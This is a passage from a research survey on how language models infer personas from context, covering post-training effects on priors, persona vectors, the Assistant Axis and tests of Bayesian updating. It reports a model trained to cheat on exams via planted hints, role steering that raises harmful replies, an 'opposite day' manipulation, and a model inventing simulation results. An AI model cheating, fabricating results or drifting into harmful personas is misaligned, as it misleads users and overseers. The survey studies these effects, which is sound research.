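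*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports an experiment with continuous prose in which the model's surprise at in-character text fell over several dozen tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had written the passages in the roles of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, each describing what they think about when looking at the stars. Over the first 20 tokens, the passages were two to three times as surprising under an ordinary assistant prompt as under the matching role prompt.

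Those figures are running averages from the first token, so they still include the early surprises, and the adjustment may have been faster than the curves show. A couple of sentences may be enough to identify a pirate. But pirates and drill sergeants have unusually distinctive voices, whereas a person with strict views on promises might write like anyone else. The test also covered only three roles and one question.

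Other work supplies parts of a better test. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of short persona statements in log odds, which is the right unit, but they compared one attribute at a time, so their results don't show how evidence accumulates over a passage. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does measure accumulation, by asking models for a probability after each short piece of written evidence about a scientific claim and adding up the changes in log odds. The model that moved furthest, Qwen3 without reasoning, also made the least accurate forecasts, so a large shift isn't necessarily justified. To apply this method to value questions, researchers would ask the same question after each added sentence, using a fresh copy of the conversation each time so that earlier answers didn't become evidence.

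For value questions and ordinary prose, the closest evidence to such a curve comes from Geng and colleagues, who had models read long political texts. On progressive topics, answers typically shifted early or not at all, even when the model read much more. Elsewhere, the share of changed answers kept rising with the number of tokens read. A steep discount on later text would produce the first pattern, and widely spread transition points across questions could produce the second. Because the equation can fit both patterns, neither counts as a successful prediction.

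If a phrase adds a fixed amount to the log odds, it should move an undecided answer further than a nearly settled one, which would be simple to test. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment on moral dilemmas, a model's initial preference made no difference to the size of its shift, which counts slightly against this prediction. But the added clauses changed the dilemmas themselves, so they may not have changed the log odds by the same amount each time. A fairer test would put the same unrelated passage before questions whose initial answers range from nearly certain to evenly split.

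## What post-training changes: the prior or the knowledge

Developers post-train a chat model partly so that it won't answer the way a psychopath or a narcissist would. This training could make such personas less probable at the start of a conversation but leave the model just as able to portray them. Or it could damage the model's knowledge of them, so that it can no longer recognise or produce their answers. Researchers can't tell which has happened by testing the model with an empty context, because it answers as the default persona either way.

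### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses predict different behaviour once the context contains a lot of evidence for the unwanted persona. If only the prior has fallen, the S-curve of behaviour against evidence shifts right without changing shape, so the model needs more evidence to change but changes just as completely. If the model has lost the ability to portray the persona, the curve levels off at a lower height. If it has lost the ability to recognise the persona's answers, each example provides less evidence and the curve rises more slowly.

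The transition-point formula from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* shows how much a lower prior delays the transition. With the same invented values as before ($\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering), a persona with a prior of 1% reaches its transition point at about 21 examples. The number of examples needed with these values is the square of the prior log odds, so cutting the prior to 0.1% raises it only to about 48. To move the transition point past 1,000 examples, post-training would have to cut the prior to about 2 in 100 trillion.

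Post-training can delay the transition without lowering the prior. If it left the prior at 1% but halved $\gamma$, the strength of the evidence, the transition point would move from 21 examples to about 84. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires the whole curve, including where it levels off.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve with separate terms for the prior and the knowledge. They assume that the examples in the context all come from one hidden task and are independent given that task. For a target task and one alternative, the probability that the model gives to the next example after reading $n$ of them is

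$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

If $K = 1$, the denominator is the probability of the examples so far, and the numerator is the probability of those examples followed by one more. The fitted numbers have these meanings:

- $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the target task and the alternative.
- $P^+$ is the probability of an example from the target task if the model is certain that this is the task. Arora and colleagues interpret it as the model's knowledge of the task.
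- $P^-$ is the probability of the same example under the alternative.
- $K$ is the efficiency of learning. It allows for examples that contain many tokens or differ in how informative they are.

As in the mixture formula, each example adds $K \ln(P^+/P^-)$ to the log odds of the target task, and the curve levels off at $P^+$. If post-training changed only the prior, only $\rho^+$ would change. A fall in $K$ is harder to interpret, because it slows the curve only if $P^+/P^-$ doesn't rise enough to offset it.

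### Fine-tuning on synthetic text

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, with five equally common sources. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected, and $K$ was higher for longer examples. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the law predicted the rest with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for three non-Bayesian alternatives. With the first 10%, however, a plain power law did slightly better.

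They then continued training the models on text from just one of the five sources, which is a simple form of supervised fine-tuning. A modest amount of this training abruptly concentrated the prior on that source but barely changed the models' knowledge of the other four. Further training reduced that knowledge too. In larger models the prior took more training to shift, whereas the knowledge began to change after about the same amount of training at every size. If that trend continued to chat-model sizes, the knowledge might change before the prior. But the largest of these models had only 114 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

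Preference training, by contrast, lowered $P^+$ for all five sources, including the preferred one. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred texts came from one source and the rejected texts from the other four. Because DPO rewards only the difference between the two probabilities, both can fall as long as the rejected text's falls further. DPO also changed the shape of the learning curves, and all four laws fitted them less well as training went on.

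### Llama before and after post-training

The same paper fitted the law to seven instruction-tuned models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 405B. The contexts contained examples from two reasoning tests, from yes-or-no questionnaires on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, or from a set of dialogues in which an assistant complies with requests that a safety-trained model should refuse.

The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.160 to 0.168 for the three non-Bayesian curves, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Much of the average error comes from the harmful requests, which none of the curves fitted well. On the persona questionnaires, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 405B was below 0.02.

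They also compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, the pretrained model, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat model made from it. Post-training lowered the fitted prior for all three personas and for granting harmful requests, but in both models the posterior still saturated as examples accumulated. They took this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

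The other fitted numbers complicate this conclusion. For the personas, the table gives a range for $P^+$ because the fit covered both answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite.

| Behaviour | $P^+$, Base | $P^+$, Instruct | $K$, Base | $K$, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
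| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

Post-training didn't remove these personas, since the Instruct model ended up giving their answers far more reliably than the Base model. It also changed more than the prior. Part of the gap between the models may be an artefact, because the Base model's performance got worse in long contexts. But the direction of the gap fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that post-training usually strengthened the effect of persona descriptions.

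For harmful requests, $P^+$ fell by more than half, which is a loss of knowledge under Arora and colleagues' interpretation. But that number is unreliable, because the Bayesian law's error for the Instruct model was about ten times as large on harmful requests as on the personas. Even on the three personas, the law fitted this model slightly worse than each of the other curves. The division into prior and knowledge therefore depends on an equation that the data don't particularly favour.

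### Newer evidence and heavier training

In 2024, Arora and colleagues suggested that post-training might leave knowledge intact because it used far less computation than pretraining. Developers have since expanded post-training a lot.

The clearest example of a change in the prior alone comes from small transformers. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained them on sequences of labels, with a quarter of the sequences following a richer kind of rule than the rest. Further training without the richer rules cut the models' implied prior on those rules from 25% to about 1 in 25 million. The models still responded to evidence almost exactly as a Bayesian predictor with that tiny prior would. Training on the original data restored the old behaviour in 200 to 600 steps.

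Li and colleagues also trained some of the models to maximise a reward instead of predicting accurately. This did not change the prior, but it multiplied the log odds of the predictions by eight to ten, which made the predictions much more extreme. Neither hypothesis allows for such sharpening. It might partly explain why Llama's $P^+$ rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1, though nobody has tested that.

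The result doesn't fully hold for real language models. Li and colleagues gave the same kind of sequence to 14 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After three anomalies that pointed to a richer rule, the models shifted their predictions by 9% to 43% of the ideal amount. A Bayesian predictor with a prior of just 0.5% would have shifted by more than 80%. No prior reproduced the models' response curves, and no stage of post-training changed their shape.

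*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provides the strongest evidence that heavy post-training does more than lower a prior. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open, where each answer expresses one side of a cultural value. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 to pick one side, then tested them on new questions. They measured which answer each copy gave by default, whether it could answer from either side when told to, and whether it could recognise which side an answer expressed. Finally, they trained the same copies on recognition questions alone.

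| Share of new questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

There are signs that the training overrode the models' knowledge without erasing it, although this looks like lost knowledge because a model that can't recognise a persona's answers should learn little from examples of them. Random guessing would get both sides right on about 25% of the questions, and these models did much worse, apparently because they gave the trained side's answer whatever the question was. When told to take the other side and answer in their own words, the same models still leaned towards that side on average, scoring 5.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement, down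 from 6.3 before training.

The quick recovery also suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, although recognition training supplies correct answers and may have retaught some of it. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so part of the recovery could come from transfer between similar prompts.

Light training can change a model's default while leaving its access to other views mostly intact, but heavier training can damage that access as well. Dierking and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini at several strengths, and in every case the default moved almost completely to the trained side. At the weakest strength, the model could still recognise and follow both sides on more than 80% of questions. At the strongest, both figures fell below 25%. However, they trained on a single value at a time, using multiple-choice questions in which the same side was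 always the right answer, and they don't present this setup as representative of commercial post-training.

Released chat models show a milder loss. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it was worse in only 2 of 24. One explanation they offer is that tuning creates very strong priors. If so, the tuned models should catch up given enough examples, but the contexts held at most 1,024 tokens, which may be too few to show this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned Qwen models match human behaviour less well than their pretrained versions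 do, and that the gap has grown with each generation. Heavier post-training could have widened the gap by doing more damage, but a stronger prior could also explain it.

Deliberate attempts to erase a persona have gone badly. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tried to remove an impolite persona from Llama 3.1 8B. One method made the model much less likely to reproduce the persona's sample answers, but the score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, because the model could still be rude in other words. Two other methods scored above 70, but they damaged the model's output so much that only 19 of 250 replies could be judged for one method and 3 of 250 for the other. Ordinary post-training leaves a model fluent, so it is unlikely to have erased a persona completely.

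A behaviour can also remain easy to bring back after a model has been trained against it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on exam questions by following planted hints, then used supervised fine-tuning to stop it. Cheating fell from 70.3% to 5.9%, well below the original model's 26.1%. But across their experiments, behaviours suppressed this way were often easy to bring back with further training.

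Most of these experiments concern behaviour that someone trained against directly, but developers presumably don't train chat models against being strict about promises. The prior on the grandfather-like character may have fallen only because post-training made the default persona much more probable, and there is less reason to think the model lost any knowledge of people like him.

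## How a persona is represented inside the model

If a chat model can still portray people unlike its default persona, its activations should differ when it does so, and changing those activations should change which persona it portrays. Researchers have tested both predictions on open-weight models, whose activations they can read and alter.

### Activations and directions

A transformer processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and the next layer reads this list and adds to its values. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers, and a point's position along the direction is a single number called its projection.

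To find the direction for a trait, researchers use the same method as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues did for steering, and subtract the average activation over replies without the trait from the average over replies with it:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

If a model had only two numbers per token, and its cruel replies averaged (5, 2) and its kind ones (1, 2), then $v$ would be (4, 0), so only the first number tracks cruelty. Individual replies also differ in topic and length, but these incidental differences mostly cancel out over many replies. Any other consistent difference between the two sets, such as tone of voice, stays in $v$.

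### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a July 2025 paper of that name. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair induces a trait such as evil or sycophancy, and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies to average. In a later version from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), a second model scores every reply for the trait and for coherence, and only replies that pass on both are averaged.

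A difference between two averages could be a by-product of the trait rather than a cause of it, so the causal test is steering, which means adding these vectors to a model's activations. Marks and colleagues report that steering induces the corresponding behaviour, and that system prompts, in-context examples of a trait and training data all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. The second finding matters most for in-context persona inference, because it means that reading text and training on text have a common effect inside the model. Marks and colleagues take it as a sign that training, too, works somewhat like conditioning on evidence. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5-14B, training examples that pushed activations further along the evil vector led to more evil replies after training.

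Chen and colleagues also broke the evil vector down into finer features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text about those topics. Together, these features look more like a type of person than a single habit. But Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding representations from pretraining than ones created by post-training, which would bias the evidence towards their own view.

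### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues then mapped whole characters instead of single traits in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026). They had three chat models play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts, giving 1,200 replies. A judge model discarded replies that didn't show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector. Many roles got two vectors, one for replies that fully took on the character and one for those that still mentioned being an AI.

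Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the next most important direction, and so on. Covering 70% of the variance among the roles took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. It would take hundreds if the roles had nothing in common. Personas therefore differ mainly along a fairly small number of dimensions, as one would expect if traits cluster within characters. The same components explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies. The rest presumably reflects the replies' content and sentence structure.

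The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It runs from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant is almost at the evaluator end of this component, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation across all fully played roles.

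Steering a model along this axis changes the persona it adopts. One experiment used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models would normally play while still identifying as an AI. When steered away from the assistant end, the models increasingly claimed to be someone else. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it, but the steered model said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made some models mystical and theatrical, which is strange if the axis simply leads to other ordinary people.

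Position on the axis also moderately predicts later behaviour. Lu and colleagues had the models answer a harmless question in each role, measured where the reply fell on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. One reason it doesn't account for more is that the axis measures how far the model has moved from its default, but gives little indication of whose values it has moved towards. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the assistant. The role prompt was still in the context for the second reply, so it could have caused both the position and the harm.

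What researchers can conclude about a value shift caused by a user's story depends on where in the conversation they measure the model's activations. Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which a model had taken on a persona called Aura, and kept the model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies. During the user's turns, its activations still followed nearly the same path as in the original conversation. They suggest that the axis represents the user during those turns, and that the model recovers its own persona from its earlier replies through attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on previous tokens. The experiment is small, but it means that if activations move while a model reads about a grandfather's hardware shop, the model might only be representing the grandfather or his grandchild.

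### Persona directions before post-training

Under the theory, pretraining supplies the personas, so these directions should already exist in a base model. Lu and colleagues took role-play replies written by the chat version of Gemma, ran them through the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components closely matched those of the chat model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means an identical direction. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads their replies, but because the chat model wrote all the text, the experiment didn't test whether the base model would portray them in the same way.

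Steering base models towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, which was taken from chat models, changed how they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. So the default persona seems to build on helpful human characters already present in the base model, with the idea of being an AI added later.

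Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from text that the base model wrote itself, at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers gave the model a description of someone called Alex, who wants to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of training, roughly when the model could first write text coherent enough to measure. The evil vector reached its full steering effect early, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

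Those early vectors also steered the finished chat model, so a direction computed from third-person stories about Alex changed the assistant's own answers. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same machinery for describing a character and for answering as one. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so the directions changed considerably during training, even though the early ones still worked on the final model. Of the post-training stages, preference training weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy the most. These findings cover four traits in one small model, although a second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

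### Moving towards a persona, statement by statement

All these directions come from prompts that specify which character to play or describe. The May 2026 experiment in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* is closer to inference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to identify the persona from first-person statements. The weight on psychopathy rose as the model processed more of them.

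Yan, Yang and Zhong computed a vector for each of three personas from lists of 128 statements. They then gave the model lists of different statements by the same personas, and wrote its activation $h$ as

$$h - \mu \approx \beta_1 \theta_1 + \beta_2 \theta_2 + \beta_3 \theta_3, \qquad \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 = 1$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the three personas for lists of that length, the $\theta$s are the persona vectors with their own average subtracted, and the $\beta$s are the weights. After 128 statements, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96 across the three personas. This is as close to 1 as the method could be expected to get, since a vector built from only two of its three source lists gave a weight of 0.94 when the third was measured against it.

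The activations start between the personas and gradually move to the correct one, although nobody tells the model which one that is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly.

The path is much less distinct at the start, though, which is the part that matters for rapid shifts. After four statements from the psychopathic persona, its weight was 0.50, but this is a faint signal because the three vectors together explained only 5% of the variance in the activations. After 128 statements, they explained 72%.

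The persona was also visible at the first layer of both models. Yan and colleagues explain that the order of the statements doesn't matter, so one attention layer can summarise them by pooling. This result is compatible with Bayesian inference, where a simple tally is sometimes enough evidence, but we would also see it if the model were pooling the vocabulary of the statements without working out anything about the speaker.

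Unlike the small transformers in the same paper, Llama has no known posterior to compare these weights with. The weights move in the right direction, but it isn't clear whether they move by the right amount. Yan and colleagues call this qualitative evidence. They also did not steer Llama with these vectors, so it isn't known whether the vectors affect its answers.

### Speaker, style or instruction

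Persona inference predicts a causal direction that moves with the context, but we would also find one if the model followed instructions or matched a style without weighing any evidence. The method for extracting persona vectors compares a model told to be evil with a model told not to be, so the vectors could represent obedience to that instruction. The vectors from stories about Alex and from lists of statements are evidence against obedience as a complete explanation.

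Style is harder to rule out. Izawa and colleagues traced the persona vectors for six traits in two small chat models to attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. In each model, three heads in one layer contributed most to the vectors, and they were largely the same three whether the trait was evil, humour or helplessness. Steering only those heads was enough to bring out the traits. The researchers named them "Style Modulation Heads" because they mainly affect style and have little effect on factual content. If a few heads adjust any character's style, the vectors may capture how a character talks better than what it values.

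Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) raise a more direct problem in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four small chat models with directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people, including one that followed the persona-vector recipe. The models then filled in personality questionnaires and played two gambling games, in which they chose how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon. The directions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but had no clear effect on play in any of 40 tests. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed play but had no clear effect on the questionnaire answers.

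A persona, as defined earlier, assigns a probability to every answer, so a model steered towards a gambler persona should both claim to like risk and turn over more cards. These vectors apparently capture how risk-takers describe themselves more than how they act. This weakens an explanation of behaviour more than one of stated values, and it fits Geng and colleagues' finding that stated positions and actions can change by different amounts.

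Context can also change a trait without moving activations much along the trait's direction. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), telling models to be cynical sharply lowered the empathy of their replies but hardly moved their activations along the empathy direction. Steering along that direction, by contrast, changed both together in Llama and Mistral. The prompt must have worked mostly through something other than the empathy direction, so a model may have changed even if its activations have not moved along a persona vector.

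The meaning of a direction in a model's activations can depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated ethical from unethical answers. After a user declared "opposite day" and the context showed a couple of reversed answers, the unethical answers moved to the ethical end of that direction. The direction may always have tracked which answer was expected.

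Lampinen and colleagues then fitted a direction for factual truth that withstood this trick. During a conversation about the model's consciousness, it still reversed for questions on that topic, but not for general science questions. Replaying a conversation that Gemma had never taken part in was enough to cause the reversal, whereas a science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. They think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. The weaker effect of the story supports this explanation, because the assistant's own turns contain evidence about who is speaking that a story mostly lacks.

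None of these experiments varied how strongly a text supports a persona while keeping its style and vocabulary the same. An experiment could do this by presenting the same statements once as the speaker's own views and once as quotations the speaker rejects. If the activations moved equally far in both cases, the model would be matching the words, but if they moved only for the speaker's own views, it would be using the statements as evidence of the persona.

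## Whether the updating obeys Bayes' rule

Persona inference borrows its mathematics from Bayes' rule, and several groups have tested whether language models update as the rule requires. Their results look contradictory, partly because they bear on three different claims:

- A model reports the correct probabilities when someone asks for them.
- A model's predictions are coherent, meaning that they fit together as the predictions of a single set of beliefs, accurate or not.
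- A model's behaviour is roughly what a posterior over personas would predict.

The explanation of value shifts needs only the claim about behaviour. A model can satisfy that claim and fail the others, just as people can judge strangers sensibly without being able to state or defend a probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which could truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. But some of the explanation's finer predictions depend on coherence. For example, if log odds add, two opposing passages should cancel out in either order.

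### Two properties of a Bayesian learner

Observations are exchangeable if their order carries no information. With the two biased coins from earlier, for example, heads then tails is exactly as probable as tails then heads. In symbols, for observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and any reordering $\sigma$,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = p(y_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, y_{\sigma(n)})$$

A Bayesian who thinks the flips are independent given the coin $\theta$ assigns them the probability

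$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)$$

The product is the same in any order, so the predictions can't depend on order. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a learner that treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable predicts exactly as some Bayesian would.

The martingale property concerns predictions further ahead:

$$p(y_{n+1} = y \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) = p(y_{n+k} = y \mid y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

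A Bayesian who treats observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability, must predict the same distribution for the next observation as for any later one, given the same data. To test whether a language model does this, researchers have it generate the observations in between many times and average its later predictions. For a Bayesian, this average matches the original prediction, because samples from its own predictions contain no new information.

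With the coins, the predicted chance of heads after one head is 68%. Suppose the learner now generates a flip from its own prediction and treats it as real. The flip is heads 68% of the time, which raises the prediction to 76.5%, and tails 32% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. The weighted average of the two new predictions is still 68%.

### Martingale tests, old and new

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three kinds of synthetic data: flips of a biased coin, numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean, and short written patient records in which a symptom made a disease more likely. The prompt told the model that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. The model then continued the data many times, and the researchers compared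 its drift with that of an exact Bayesian predictor.

After reading 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. They left that range more often when they generated 100 more. Results were worse on the other data, even for short continuations. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted on data drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on patient records, both failed that test.

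Long continuations are a harsh test because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this problem and removed outlying continuations because of it.

Another test measured whether the models became more certain at the right rate. When the number of coin flips quadruples, the spread of a Bayesian's estimates of the coin's bias should roughly halve. The spread shrank more slowly than that for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the right rate.

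Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this result to argue that AI agents should leave belief updating to a separate Bayesian controller. But all the models in Falck and colleagues' experiment are several generations old, and generating random numbers is an unusual task for a chat model.

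In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that is closer to ordinary use, though on small models. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the context. In the main example, Llama's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

Settling didn't improve the answers. On a test of common sense, Llama got 78% of questions right when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers used the distribution of its repeated answers. Starting the list with five answers the model had given separately reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. A model's first few answers can therefore change its later ones without adding any information. If value questions work the same way, some of the drift in a conversation is incoherence. No comparable test of a 2026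 frontier model appears to exist.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning. If a model's initial belief predicts which way its reasoning will move that belief, the reasoning isn't just responding to evidence. In models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, reasoning predictably strengthened the initial belief, both when the model reasoned alone and when it debated.

Such failures also have causes other than sensitivity to order. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) altered models trained for simple decision problems so that the order of the context could not affect them, and the models still failed every martingale test. The predictions of a model that ignores order can still drift as the number of observations grows.

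### Calculating a posterior on request

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reports that language models that answer without reasoning first generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. The results are very different when models reason before answering.

Filbry and colleagues first tested whether models' probabilities were coherent, using forecasting questions about politics, technology and similar subjects. If a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, someone can sell it bets on both at those prices and profit whatever happens. The researchers looked for such sure losses in 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they found sure losses in more than half the sets for almost every model and type of error. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini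 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So a model can make its answers consistent when they are all in the same conversation, but it doesn't carry one fixed set of probabilities from conversation to conversation.

Two further tasks tested updating. In a game of 20 questions about 40 animals, the researchers compared a model's beliefs with those it should have reached given its own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal. This is another test of coherence, since the estimates could be wrong. In the other task, the model had to identify an invented protein from measurements. The prompt gave the prior and every relevant probability distribution, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior.

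Five open-weight models, from Qwen 2.5 32B to Gemma 4 31B, failed both tasks when they had to answer immediately. By the end, they assigned the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or measurements.

Reasoning closed most of the gap between the models' answers and the correct posteriors for the three models that supported it. In a protein example, the correct posterior after one measurement was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for the other. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and exactly the correct figures with it. In the animal game, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

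Some versions of the protein task have no exact formula and require simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run code, so in one example it made up simulation results and gave a protein a probability of 85% when the correct value was 26%. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 27%.

The protein task tests whether a model can report correct probabilities. Current models with reasoning and tools can, but that is weak evidence about value shifts. The reasoning models wrote out the formula, worked through the arithmetic for each protein and often rechecked it for thousands of tokens. A user who tells a story about a grandfather supplies no prior or likelihoods, and the model doesn't have to calculate anything to answer as the grandfather would. So a model that fails the protein task could still infer personas well.

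### Order effects, mistaken and legitimate

Several experiments from 2026 held the evidence fixed and changed only its order. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Qwen families a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and had them predict the rest. The same points in a different order could lead to different final predictions, whereas a standard statistical method with fixed settings always gave the same ones. The models' confidence also dipped before it recovered, and the dip came earlier when the most informative points came first. A dip alone isn't irrational, since a surprising observation can make a Bayesian less sure, but the dependence of the final predictions on order is a failure of coherence here.

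The order of written evidence also affects models' beliefs. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) balanced the documents for and against a claim, and found that models kept more of their prior belief when the documents supporting it came first. Paraphrases of a document were often almost as persuasive as separate documents, which is the double counting that Shao and colleagues found in weaker models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that moving a strong piece of evidence to the front of a context shifted the model's belief by the same amount before and after training that rewarded accurate probabilities, so this training evidently neither caused nor removed the order effect.

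Some order effects arise because a model stays consistent with what it has just written. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery and asked for the probability that this person was the doctor. Claude answered 100% in all 210 trials in which it had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Its median answer in the other trials was 95%.

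This order effect was more than twice as large as in people (effect sizes of 0.74 and 0.33). But in nearly every trial, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. After Claude wrote down that estimate, 100% was the only answer consistent with Bayes' rule.

Sentences in a conversation are not exchangeable, because their order often should affect what a model infers. "I was only joking" changes the meaning of what came before it, and an answer makes sense only after its question. A user who praises strict promise-keeping and then says they have changed their mind holds a different view from one who says the same things in the reverse order. A model that gives different answers when someone rearranges the sentences may therefore be updating correctly.

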